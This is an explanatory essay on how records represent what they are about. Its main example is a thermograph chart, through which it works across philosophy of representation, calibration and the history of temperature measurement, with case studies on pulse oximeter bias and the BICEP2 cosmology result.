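# How a graph, a recording or an internal state can represent a real process

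## What does it mean to say that a record is about something?

A representation is something that is about something else and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Maps, portraits and sentences are representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) lists scientific examples that include thermometer readings, X-ray pictures, flow charts, equations and theories. Philosophers call the property of being about something *aboutness* or *intentionality*, which in this technical sense has little to do with intending to act. A seismogram is about an earthquake, and a memory may be about a past afternoon. Neuroscientists and computer scientists also attribute aboutness to patterns of activity in brains and artificial neural networks. There is no agreement on what gives any of these things its aboutness. The main candidates are a reliable physical connection,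 a shared structure, a function, and the presence of someone who reads the representation.

### The thermograph

A simple example is the thermograph, which the Glossary of Meteorology defines as a self-recording thermometer. Its sensor is usually a coil of two joined metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the coil's curvature changes with the air temperature. One end of the coil is fixed to the instrument's frame. The other end moves a lever, which moves a pen up or down on a sheet of paper on a slowly turning drum. ELE's *Thermograph -15 to + 65 Deg C* comes with 52 of these sheets, one for each week of the year. Each sheet has a printed grid, with degrees up the side and days and hours along the bottom, and over the week the pen draws a single wavering line across it.

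The ink line is the *vehicle*, the physical thing that does the representing. The *target* is what the line is about, here the air temperature at the weather station over the week. The *content* is the condition the target must have been in for the line to be correct. If the line stands at 24 °C at two o'clock on Tuesday afternoon, the content of that point is that the air was at 24 °C at that time. The ink's color and any smudges are not part of the content. The difficulty is that the content can differ from the actual air temperature.

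A record is accurate to the extent that its content matches how its target actually was. People set the standard for how accurate it must be. *Measurement of Temperature*, the World Meteorological Organization's guide for observers, asks for a thermograph chart that can be read to 0.2 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius) but allows the instrument an error of up to 1 K. An observer can therefore read differences on the chart that are smaller than the instrument's permitted error.

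Something *misrepresents* its target when it represents that target inaccurately. Many stations use one chart in summer and another in winter, and at each change an observer has to shift the pen arm to suit the new scale. If the observer shifts it three degrees too far, a whole week of readings will be three degrees too high, but the line will still be about the air temperature. A smear left across the same grid by the observer's sleeve isn't a mistaken record of a cold snap, because it is not about the temperature at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an inaccurate representation "a misrepresentation but not a non-representation".

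It is sometimes unclear what a record is about. Thermographs stand inside a louvred box, or screen, which keeps the sun off them. According to WMO, the air inside the screen can be as much as 2.5 K warmer than the air outside in strong sunshine with no wind, and perhaps 0.5 K cooler on a clear, still night. A thermograph working perfectly will then record the temperature inside the screen correctly, but its line will be wrong for the air outside. Whether the chart contains an error depends on which air it is about, and we can't determine that by examining the line alone.

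### Brentano's problem

The philosopher Franz Brentano brought aboutness into modern philosophy with his 1874 book *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. To distinguish the subject matter of psychology from that of physical science, he proposed that every mental phenomenon has an object, such as the thing we affirm or deny in judgement, or the thing we love or desire. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* reports his view that no physical phenomenon has an object in this way.

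Tim Crane points out in *Brentano on intentionality* that Brentano's "physical phenomena" were colours, sounds and warmth as they appear in experience, although later readers have often taken Brentano's claim to be about matter. His phrase "intentional inexistence" meant that the object exists *in* the mental act, not that it does not exist. Still, his contrast between mental and physical phenomena is awkward when applied to physical things in the ordinary sense, because the ink on a thermograph chart is physical and yet is about the air.

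By 1911 Brentano had come to doubt that aboutness is just another relation like those between physical things. He observed that if one house is larger than another, both must exist, but if someone thinks of something, only the thinker must exist. He concluded that thinking of something only resembles a relation, and he called it "quasi-relational". In *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, Crane gives the puzzle in the form philosophers discuss today: anything that stands in a relation must exist, Pegasus does not exist, and people nevertheless think about Pegasus.

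The same problem arises outside the mind, because models and charts can also represent things that don't exist. Physicists once built models of the ether, and chemists had models of phlogiston, though neither exists. A novelist could draw a temperature chart for a weather station on an invented island. The chart would have content, such as a hard frost on Thursday night, but there would be no real air temperature to make it right or wrong.

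Error is odd for a related reason. The line on the paper can be wrong, even though none of the physical steps that produce it can be mistaken. The metal coil bends as far as its temperature, its stiffness and the friction in the bearings make it bend, and the pen ends up where the coil and the lever put it.

The relation between a record and what it is about runs in one direction. A photograph of the cracks in an aeroplane's wing is about the wing, but the wing is not about the photograph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the point behind this example to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Many physical connections have no such direction. Someone who knew a thermograph well could work out the temperature of the air from the line, or the line from the temperature, yet the air is not about the line. Causation does run one way, from the air to the pen, but the clockwork, the friction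 on the spindle and the hand that last turned the screw also help to cause the line, and we do not normally say that the line is about any of them.

### Icon, index and symbol

A chart, a portrait and a word seem to be about things in quite different ways, and Brentano's contrast does not capture those differences. The best-known classification of signs comes from the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, whose posthumous *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994) distinguishes three kinds by what connects each sign to its object.

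An *icon* refers to its object through its own features, typically by resembling it. It would keep those features even if the object had never existed; Peirce's example is a pencil streak that represents a geometrical line. Many diagrams look nothing like their objects and resemble them only in how their parts are related.

An *index* refers to its object because the object has affected it. Peirce's example is a bullet-hole in a piece of mould. Without the shot there would have been no hole, but the hole is there whether or not anyone connects it with a shot. A weathercock is likewise an index of the wind's direction, because the wind turns it.

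A *symbol*, such as a word, refers to its object through a rule or habit of interpretation, and without that interpretation it would not be a sign.

Peirce thought that a sign could belong to more than one of these kinds. He classed photographs, which seem to be plain icons, as indices in one respect, because the camera physically forces the picture to correspond to the scene point by point. He also doubted that anyone could produce an absolutely pure index.

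The thermograph chart is an index because the air moved the pen. It is also an icon, because the line rises and falls in the same order as the temperature did, and a symbol, because the printed numbers mean degrees Celsius by an agreement that the paper does not contain. A chart can have some of these properties without the others. If a forger copies last week's curve by hand onto a fresh chart and writes this week's date on it, the copy has the right sort of shape and the right numbers, but this week's air did not produce it. If everyone forgot what the numbers stood for, the line would still be an effect of the air and still rise and fall with the temperature, but nobody could read 24 °C from it.

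Peirce held that icons and indices by themselves assert nothing. An icon amounts to "suppose there were a thing like this", and an index to "look there!". If he is right, no single feature of the chart makes it correct or incorrect about Tuesday. The pen's connection with the air determines which week and station the chart is about, while the height of the line, together with the scale, specifies what conditions there are supposed to have been.

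### Natural and non-natural meaning

In his 1957 article "Meaning", the British philosopher Paul Grice drew a different distinction, one that bears directly on error. He called the sense in which smoke means fire, or certain spots mean measles, *natural* meaning. If there is no fire, then the smoke did not mean fire, so natural meaning cannot be false. He called the sense in which three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full *non-natural* meaning. The three rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rings by mistake when half the seats are empty. Grice traced non-natural meaning to people's intentions, roughly the intention to get an audience to believe something by having it recognise that intention.

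A thermograph line seems to have both sorts of meaning. When the sun has heated the screen, a high point on the line naturally means a warm coil but not a warm afternoon, since the afternoon was not that warm. By the printed scale, the same point also means that the air was at 24 °C, which may be false. So only the second sort of meaning allows for error. Yet the chart differs considerably from the bus bell, because nobody produced Tuesday's line to tell anyone anything. The manufacturer printed the scale beforehand, and the instrument drew the line automatically. Some philosophers hope to explain all meaning, including error, in terms of natural meaning, while others appeal to the people who make and read the charts.

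This disagreement rests on a distinction between *original* content, which something has without any interpreter, and *derived* content, which it has only because someone assigns or reads it. Morse code clearly has derived content. Mark Bickhard explains in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* that three dots stand for the letter S only because they get their content from the letter.

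### Four tests for an answer

These difficulties give us some way to judge theories of representation before we know which is true. Three of the four tests below correspond to conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets for any account of scientific representation. The other test, about a definite target, comes more from cases like the sun-heated screen.

An account of what a record is about must allow a line to be about the air and wrong about it. An account on which the line represents whatever put the pen where it was doesn't allow this. It implies that the line from the hot screen correctly represents a hot screen, that the line from the badly set pen correctly represents cooler air and a careless observer, and that no thermograph record has ever been wrong.

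An account of representation has to explain its direction, since the chart is about the air but the air is not about the chart. Likeness alone can't explain this, because if the curve is like the temperature's rise and fall, the rise and fall is also like the curve. Physical interaction alone has a similar problem. Peirce noted that when a force acts between two particles, either may serve as an index of the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* separates accounts that mention only the representing thing and its target from accounts that add a person who uses one to stand for the other. Adding a user supplies the direction, though we may then want to know what gives the user's own thoughts their direction.

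**A definite target.** The height of the pen varies with the curvature of the coil, the air in the screen, the air over the field, and the reading of any other thermometer nearby. Bickhard remarks that every regularity in nature provides more correspondences than anyone could count. An account has to say why the chart is about one of these things and not the others. The look of the line doesn't settle this. *Recorder, temperature*, from the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium, describes a convertible chart recorder in its collection called the Tempscribe. With a coil of two metals it records temperature, and with an electromagnet in place of the coil it records when electric motors switch on and off. The target can therefore change completely while the paper and pen stay the same. An account must also explain the novelist's island, where the chart has content but no target, even if the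 explanation is that such a chart represents only in a looser sense.

**Learning.** People keep charts to find things out. Someone who slept through Tuesday night can see from the line that the temperature fell fastest before midnight and stayed below freezing for four hours, though nobody wrote those facts down. Philosophers call this *surrogative reasoning*, which means reasoning about one thing by examining another that stands in for it. Deciding that one thing stands for another is not enough to make such reasoning possible. The philosophers Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen hold that such a decision is enough for representation. In their example, a salt shaker stands for Madagascar because someone stipulates that it does. Their critics object that we could learn nothing about Madagascar by studying the salt shaker. Callender and Cohen answer that whether something represents is a separate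 question from whether it is useful, so on their view something can fail this test and still be a representation.

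## How does an instrument turn a process into a record, and how do we know what it tracks?

Several physical steps link the air over a field to the ink on a chart. Each step can lose information about the air or add something unrelated to it. Microphones, seismographs and radio telescopes involve much the same steps.

### From the air to the paper

An instrument starts by converting one kind of physical change into another, which engineers call *transduction*. The thermograph's coil converts a change in temperature into a change in shape. An electronic thermometer may instead use a platinum wire, whose electrical resistance rises as it warms. Both also respond to heat that doesn't come from the air. Sunlight can warm the coil, and the current used to measure the wire's resistance heats the wire a little.

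The free end of the coil moves very little, so the lever magnifies its movement, as an electronic amplifier magnifies a weak voltage. *Amplification* makes small changes visible, but it magnifies unwanted changes, such as a tremor in the coil's mounting, as much as the coil's bending. *Filtering* weakens some variations, usually the fast ones, and lets others through. Engineers often add filters, for instance to suppress mains hum, but every sensor also acts as a filter because it takes time to respond.

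A pen draws a continuous line, but a digital logger takes readings at intervals, which is called *sampling*. Sampling can produce a pattern that the process never had. Suppose the air warms and cools regularly every two minutes, and a logger with a very fast sensor takes a reading every 110 seconds. Each reading falls ten seconds earlier in the cycle than the one before, so the stored readings rise and fall once every 22 minutes, although the air temperature has no such slow cycle. Engineers call this effect *aliasing* and prevent it by filtering out fast variations before sampling, because afterwards nobody can tell the false slow wave from a real one using the readings alone.

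Storage also limits the detail a record can keep. If a week's chart is 30 centimetres long, each hour gets less than 2 millimetres. A pen line half a millimetre wide then covers about a quarter of an hour, so a two-minute swing in temperature would only thicken the line.

### What a slow sensor leaves out

The effect of a sensor's slowness can be worked out exactly. Take an electronic thermometer whose temperature T changes at a rate proportional to the gap between it and the air temperature A:

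dT/dt = (A − T)/τ

Here τ (tau) is the *time constant*, the time the sensor takes to register about 63 per cent of a sudden change. In this example, we assume it is 60 seconds.

Suppose the air temperature rises and falls smoothly over a range of 2 degrees, completing a cycle every two minutes. The sensor's reading settles into a cycle with the same period P, but the air reverses before the sensor can reach either extreme. The sensor's range is the air's range multiplied by 1/√(1 + (2πτ/P)²), and its reading lags by (P/2π) × arctan(2πτ/P). With a time constant τ of 60 seconds and a period of 120 seconds, 2πτ/P is π. The factor is then about 0.30, so the sensor records a range of about 0.6 degrees, about 24 seconds late.

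For the daily cycle, P is 86,400 seconds and 2πτ/P is only about 0.004. The sensor reduces a ten-degree difference between night and afternoon by about a ten-thousandth of a degree and records it a minute late. The trace therefore shows the day's warming very accurately but the two-minute swings poorly, so whether the thermometer is accurate depends on which of them it is supposed to record.

Someone who knows the time constant can partly undo the loss. If the trace shows a two-minute swing of 0.6 degrees, they can divide by 0.30 to recover the original 2 degrees, although the division also turns an error of 0.1 degrees into one of 0.3. Someone who wrongly believed that the sensor was fast would read the trace just as correctly but conclude that the air had swung by only 0.6 degrees.

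### From the pen's position to the temperature

The philosopher of science Eran Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, distinguishes an instrument's *indication* from a *measurement outcome*. The indication is the instrument's final state, such as the position of a pointer or the digits on a display. The outcome is a claim to know something about the object, typically of the form "this quantity of this object has this value, with this uncertainty". People infer outcomes from indications, and the inference depends on what they assume about the instrument, the object and the surroundings, which is how the two people above reached different outcomes from the same indications.

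Calibration supplies much of this inference. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration as a two-step operation. The first step establishes which indications correspond to which known values of the quantity, and the second uses that relation to get a result from an indication.

A technician might put the thermograph in a chamber beside a reference thermometer. Suppose the pen reads 10.4 when the reference is at 10.0 °C, and 31.2 when it is at 30.0 °C. If the relation is a straight line, which a few more points would test, the pen reading is always 1.04 times the temperature. The technician can then work backwards from a pen reading of 26.0 to a coil temperature of 25.0 °C.

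The temperature outdoors still has to be estimated from this one. On a sunny, still afternoon the observer might estimate that the screen is 1.0 °C warmer than the air around it. The same pen position then gives 25.0 °C for the air inside the screen and 24.0 °C for the air over the field. If reading the line contributes an uncertainty of 0.1 °C, the calibration 0.2 °C and the correction for the sun 0.6 °C, and these errors are independent, the total uncertainty is usually calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. This is about 0.2 °C for the air in the screen, which needs no correction for the sun, and about 0.6 °C for the air outside.

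The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a further source of doubt, *definitional uncertainty*, which comes from vagueness about what is being measured. For example, "the air temperature at the station at two o'clock" does not specify which cubic metre of air to measure or how many seconds to average over, and a better thermometer won't remove that vagueness.

The difference between indications and outcomes helps explain how a reading can be wrong, because the outcome someone infers from a pen position can be false even though the position itself can't. The scale printed on a thermograph sheet builds in a simple version of this inference, so a reader who takes 24 °C straight from the chart relies on the manufacturer's assumptions about the coil, the lever and the conditions of use.

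### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

The reference thermometer in the chamber also had to be calibrated, and so did whatever served as its reference. Some engineers have compared a measuring instrument to a telegraph line that carries a message about the object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the measurement theorist Luca Mari saw this comparison as limited, because we can check a telegram against what the sender wrote, but we can know an object's state precisely only by measuring it.

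The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls the *coordination problem* the problem of nomic measurement. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book of that name, explains it in four steps. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. For that we need a law connecting the two, X = f(Y). But to test the law, we would already have to know the values of X.

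The problem had practical consequences, because thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are all marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, with equal divisions in between, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer 26 when the mercury one reads 50.

Even the fixed points of a temperature scale were hard to establish. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century Genevan naturalist, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water. The water then reached 112.2 °C at normal atmospheric pressure before it boiled explosively. Later scientists found that steam at standard pressure was a more reliable marker than boiling water.

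De Luc also tried to find out which liquid measured temperature correctly. He mixed ice-cold and boiling water in known proportions, calculated the temperature each mixture should have, and compared thermometers with the calculation. On a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, at a calculated 40 degrees the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. Mercury was by far the closest. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, and the chemist John Dalton objected that nobody had established this. Testing that assumption would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

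Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid by convention. The physicist Percy Bridgman at first proposed to define each quantity by the operation that measures it, so that strictly speaking different methods measure different quantities. A thermometer could then never be wrong about the temperature that its own operation defines. One objection Tal lists is that the proposal makes every measuring operation automatically reliable.

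In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set the thermometers a more modest test, which he called *comparability*. If thermometers of a certain type measure a real quantity, then instruments of that type should at least agree with one another in the same circumstances. Regnault varied features that ought not to matter and looked for disagreement. Mercury thermometers made with different glass failed the test at high temperatures, as figures from the NYU slides show (all in °C):

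| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

He varied the density of the air in air thermometers. The readings of two thermometers, one filled with much thinner air than the other, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C.

For this, Regnault had to assume very little about heat. His main assumption was that a real property has only one value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Oddly, his air thermometers contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of the small amount of air in the connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate, partly because errors there had little effect and partly because the test was whether the final readings agreed.

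Regnault showed that mercury thermometers as a type could not all be right, and that air thermometers passed the same kind of test. According to the NYU slides, he did not establish that air expands linearly with temperature. Agreement between thermometers also doesn't prove that they are accurate, since a thousand thermometers with the same fault would agree perfectly.

In Chang's account, science advanced through repeated mutual correction, or *epistemic iteration*. People began with rough judgements of hot and cold. They accepted early instruments because these mostly agreed with those judgements, then used the instruments to correct the judgements. Better instruments corrected the early ones and allowed investigators to test theories of heat, and the theories suggested further improvements to the instruments. At each stage investigators relied on a standard that they later revised. Granados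 Mateo gives the example of measuring the freezing point of mercury, for which a mercury thermometer is unsuitable. Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, a thermocouple (a junction of two metals that produces a voltage) and alcohol thermometers, and the results converged at around −40 °C. This is stronger evidence than agreement among instruments of a single type, because instruments that work on different principles are less likely to share a fault.

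Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher best known for doubting scientific realism, agrees that the circle does no harm and explains why it seems harmful. We can look at the history "from above", using present-day physics to identify where mercury gave wrong readings, or "from within", following what people at the time had reason to accept. On either view, theory and instruments come to fit each other better. The process looks unjustified only to someone who demands a starting point without assumptions.

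He also holds that a measurement locates an object in some region of a space of possible states, such as a scale of temperatures, and that a theory supplies this space. On this view, the height of a column of liquid that rises in warm rooms represents a temperature only if there is also a theory on which rooms have temperatures, and a coherent account of how the heights reflect them.

Realists about measurement think that quantities have values whether or not anyone measures them. They accept much of this history, but they also argue that different methods agree because they respond to the same property. Van Fraassen accepts that the methods cohere but does not draw this further conclusion. On either view, we can say that a particular thermograph is wrong, because other instruments can correct it.

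### Skin colour and the pulse oximeter

The pulse oximeter shows what can happen when an instrument is calibrated on people who are too similar. It clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two colours in a different proportion from oxygen-poor blood, and the device converts this proportion into a percentage, the oxygen saturation. Manufacturers calibrate the conversion by having volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers compare the light signal with blood samples from an artery.

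Michael Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with arterial samples taken from hospital patients at nearly the same time. They counted how often the blood sample showed less than 88 per cent when the oximeter showed an apparently safe 92 to 96 per cent. At one Michigan hospital, this happened in 11.7 per cent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients. In a second dataset from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 per cent. The researchers noted that the technology was originally developed in populations without much racial diversity.

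The device fails Regnault's test of comparability because it can give different readings through different skin at the same oxygen saturation, much as mercury thermometers made of different glass gave different readings at the same temperature. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, and calibrating the device on mostly light-skinned volunteers provides little information about melanin's effect. However, Sjoding and colleagues sorted patients by recorded race and did not measure their skin pigment.

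Errors in oximeter readings have affected treatment. In a study of patients with COVID-19, Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues (2022) found that oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation in Black patients compared with white patients, and that doctors were more likely to recognise Black patients' eligibility for treatment late or not at all. The US Food and Drug Administration warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect accuracy. Its 2013 guidance had asked manufacturers to test on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that would raise the minimum to 150 people, with a range of skin tones.

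### Data and phenomena

People can also be mistaken about what they have found even when their instrument is well calibrated and its readings are sound. James Bogen and James Woodward argued in 1988 that scientists should distinguish *data* from *phenomena*. A chemist who wants to know the melting point of lead takes many thermometer readings. These data vary because of impurities, drafts and small reading errors, and perhaps none of them is exactly right. They are evidence for the phenomenon, which is that lead melts at about 327 °C. This phenomenon is stable, and other laboratories can find it with other equipment.

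In 1962, Patrick Suppes argued that scientists compare a theory with a *model of the data*, a tidied version of the raw readings that satisfies certain statistical tests, rather than with the readings themselves. Leonelli (2019) reports in *What distinguishes data from models?* that Suppes thought that once scientists have put the data into this standard form, every remaining question of systematic evaluation is formal.

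Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher who studies how biologists handle data, disagrees. She followed a project on plant roots at a research centre in Aberystwyth, Wales, where much of the data were images, and distinguished seven stages of processing. The researchers' judgements about which images to keep and what to treat as data still mattered when they interpreted the results. She concludes that whether an object is data or a model depends on how researchers use it, not on its physical make-up or how much people have processed it. It is data when researchers treat it as potential evidence, even if they haven't yet decided what it might be evidence for. An arrangement of data becomes a data model when they work on it to represent a particular phenomenon.

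Her view fits the thermograph. A climatologist can average fifty years of weekly sheets to represent a warming trend, and a conservator can study the same sheets to see how the clockwork aged. But physical facts limit what the sheets can be evidence for, whatever the purpose. The sensor and pen smoothed away two-minute temperature swings, so nobody can recover them from a weekly chart.

In a prominent case from cosmology, a team had sound data but attributed them to the wrong phenomenon. BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, measured the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. (Polarised light vibrates more in one direction than in others.) In March 2014 the team announced that it had found a swirling pattern known as B-modes. Gravitational waves from the first instants of the universe would leave such a pattern. The strength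 of these waves is usually given as a ratio, r, and the team's paper, *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (2014), put r at 0.20, with a range from 0.15 to 0.27. Without such waves or some other source of the excess, a signal this strong would have been extremely improbable.

Dust in our own galaxy also emits polarised microwaves. The models of dust then available predicted a signal five to ten times too weak to explain the pattern, but the BICEP2 team acknowledged in the published paper that these models were not well enough constrained to rule dust out. BICEP2 had observed only at 150 GHz, and a map at a single frequency can't separate a signal from dust from one produced by primordial gravitational waves. The European satellite Planck had also observed at 353 GHz, where dust is much brighter relative to the background radiation. In 2015 the two teams published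 a joint analysis that included data from the Keck Array, BICEP2's sister telescope. Much of the signal matched the dust. The rest gave no significant evidence of primordial gravitational waves, only an upper limit on r of 0.12 at 95 per cent confidence.

The telescope had worked. The pattern in the sky was real, and the joint analysis did not overturn that finding. The mistake was in inferring what had produced the pattern, and the second frequency exposed it because dust and gravitational waves would produce different results there. Theories that try to explain a state's content by its causes also have to deal with the fact that one state can have several possible causes.

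### Recording and representing

The BICEP2 map was a good recording of microwaves from the sky, whatever people thought it was about. The American philosopher John Haugeland argued that recording and representing are different things in "Representational Genera", an essay on what separates pictures from language. Martin Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* summarises the essay's main example, in which someone writes a description of a dog and someone else photographs the page. Haugeland holds that the photograph only *records* the description and does not share its content. If the photograph is sharp enough, a reader can recover the words from it and learn about the dog, but the photograph's content concerns only the pattern of light and dark on the page.

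Recording in this sense is mechanical and requires no understanding. A camera records a description, a shopping list or a page of scribble equally well. Turning a picture into a description takes what Haugeland calls wits. A silhouette of the Earth gives only the overall pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint. To state from this that the Earth is round, a person has to know what usually produces such patterns. That statement could also be true of a transparent Earth, which would not produce the silhouette.

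If Haugeland is right, a photocopy of a thermograph chart is a record of ink on paper and doesn't automatically represent the weather. The original chart is harder to classify. Haugeland contrasts pictures, which represent by patterns of relations, with sentences, which pick out particular objects and properties. A reader who replied to Roth suggested a continuum from full-scale models to sentences, with graphs some way towards the sentence end, because a dot on a graph stands for an item and its position shows only a few facts about that item. If so, a thermograph line combines both kinds of representation, since its shape works like a picture, while its reference to degrees at one station in one week works more like a sentence.

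The British philosopher Roger Scruton denied that photographs represent at all. In *Photography and Representation* (1981) he compared an ideal photograph with an ideal painting. A painting can show a man who never existed, or a real man as he never looked, because it expresses the painter's thought about him. An ideal photograph has a purely causal relation to its subject, so the subject must have existed and looked roughly as it appears. Scruton concluded that the photograph expresses no thought about its subject and is closer to a mirror than to a painting. On his view, if an actress poses as Venus, she represents Venus, and the photograph only shows her doing so.

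Scruton knew that real photographers choose, crop and retouch; his claim was about what the mechanical process contributes by itself. By the same argument, a thermograph's bare line would be a trace of the air but not a representation of it. That is plausible when the line is on blank paper, where it can't be inaccurate about anything, but less plausible when the sheet is calibrated, because the line can then be three degrees too high without expressing anybody's thought about that week's weather. Scruton framed his notion of representation for works of art, and it is narrower than the one scientists need for their instruments.

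Kendall Walton, an American philosopher of art, accepted the causal difference between photographs and paintings but not Scruton's conclusion. In *Transparent Pictures* (1984) he argued that we literally see things through photographs, as we do through telescopes and in mirrors, so someone who looks at an old photograph of a great-grandfather really sees him. What a photograph shows depends on the scene, regardless of what the photographer believes. If an explorer hallucinates a dinosaur and sketches it, the sketch shows a dinosaur, but a photograph taken at the same moment doesn't. Walton also held that photographs are representations. We actually see the great-grandfather through the photograph, but we also imagine seeing him face to face, and in Walton's theory a picture represents by prompting this kind of imagining.

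However, a record can depend on a scene without letting anyone see the scene. Walton imagined a machine that responds to the light from a scene by printing a description in words. The description depends on the scene as mechanically as a photograph does, yet nobody sees the scene by reading it. He explained that seeing and reading lead to different mistakes. Someone looking at a building may take a house for a barn, because houses and barns look alike, but a reader of the printout is more likely to confuse "house" with "hearse". Temperature records show a similar difference. A person who slightly misjudges the height of a thermograph line gets the temperature slightly wrong, while a person who mistakes a 1 for a 7 in a logger's printout may be sixty degrees out, even if both records came from the same sensor on the same afternoon.

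## Which parts of a chart are convention?

The same wavy black line could be part of an electrocardiogram or part of a drawing of Mount Fuji by the Japanese artist Hokusai. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman used this example to argue that diagrams and pictures differ in which features of the ink count. A doctor reading the electrocardiogram needs the line's height at each distance along the paper and can ignore its thickness and darkness. In the drawing, thickness, colour and contrast matter too. Goodman called the drawing more *replete* because more of its features count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) describes this as a difference of degree.

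Both lines are also *dense*. Between any two heights a line could have there is a third, and however close two heights are, they may stand for different voltages or different slopes of the mountain. By contrast, a digital logger that displays temperatures from −15.0 to 65.0 °C in tenths of a degree has only 801 possible readings, and anyone can tell which one it shows.

A thermograph line is dense but not very replete, though how replete it is depends partly on who reads it. An observer who knew that fast temperature swings thicken the pen line could take a thick stretch to mean unsteady air. That observer would be reading the same ink with a different *key*, the rule that specifies which features of a chart stand for which features of its target.

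Goodman thought that even realistic pictures need a key. He held that resemblance alone doesn't make a portrait represent its sitter, because anything resembles anything else in some respect, and the system of rules in use determines which resemblances count. He said the same of perspective. Switching a picture from normal to reverse perspective doesn't change how much information it gives, so in his view we call a picture realistic when we are used to its system. He left the question of why particular marks came to stand for particular things to historians and anthropologists.

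Some scientific images are hard to fit into this account. In *Parsing pictures*, the philosopher Letitia Meynell (2013) points out that macaques and pigeons can recognise what pictures show, and it makes little sense to say that pigeons follow pictorial conventions. Laura Perini, who applied Goodman's system to science, had tried to translate scientific images into statements to show that the images can be true or false. This works well for a graph or a chemical diagram, but the content of Meynell's main example, an electron micrograph, depends on its exact pattern of grey tones, which nobody can specify completely. The microscope also produces the image mechanically, which is why biologists can use it as evidence and discover things in it.

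Meynell prefers John Willats's analysis of how different drawing systems carry spatial relations from a scene to a page, but she doesn't return to simple resemblance. Perspective makes distant objects smaller, while oblique projection keeps their size, so each system preserves some spatial facts and loses others. She would keep Goodman's approach for what she calls visual languages, such as chemical diagrams. A temperature chart belongs mostly with these. A pigeon might conceivably see a mountain in Hokusai's line, but without the labels neither a pigeon nor a person could see that a thermograph line has anything to do with temperature.

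### What the numbers preserve

The degrees printed on the sheet look like pure convention, but the choice of numbers is less free than it seems. Measurement theorists explain numbers by starting with relations that people can test without them. If we put two bodies in contact, heat flows from the warmer to the cooler. Write a ≽ b when body a is at least as warm as body b, meaning that no heat flows from b to a. A rule φ (phi) that gives each body a number represents this ordering if, for every pair of bodies,

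a ≽ b if and only if φ(a) ≥ φ(b)

Such a rule is a *structure-preserving mapping*, which pairs items in two domains so that relations in one match relations in the other. A structure here is a set of objects with relations among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a structure depends only on which objects stand in which relations, not on what the objects or relations are. So "at least as warm as" among bodies can match "at least as great as" among numbers, or "at least as high as" among points on a pen line.

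Suitable numbers don't always exist. For a finite collection of bodies, they exist exactly when we can compare any two bodies and the ordering is *transitive*, meaning that if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c. We can then assign each body a number by counting the bodies, including itself, that it is at least as warm as.

Judgements by touch don't meet this condition. If b is slightly warmer than a, and c is slightly warmer than b, someone may feel no difference between a and b or between b and c, yet feel that c is warmer than a. If "at least as warm as" meant "does not feel cooler than", no assignment of numbers could match these judgements, because a would be at least as warm as b, and b as c, but a would not be at least as warm as c.

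When one set of numbers fits an ordering, many others do too. Three bodies numbered 1, 2 and 3 stay in the same order if we renumber them 1, 4 and 9. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how freely we can change the numbers without losing what they represent. The table lists the three of his types that matter here, and each preserves everything that the types above it preserve.

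| Scale | Permitted change | Example | What the change preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Which of two things has more |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, then add any constant | Celsius, Fahrenheit | Ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Kelvin, length in metres | Ratios of values |

Measurement theorists call a statement about measured values *meaningful* only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of scale. Comparisons of averages can fail this test on an ordinal scale. On the Mohs scale, talc is 1, calcite 3 and fluorite 4, so a box with one piece each of talc and fluorite averages 2.5, while a box with two pieces of calcite averages 3. If Mohs had numbered fluorite 10 and raised the harder minerals to match, the order of the minerals would be the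 same, but the first box would average 5.5, more than the second.

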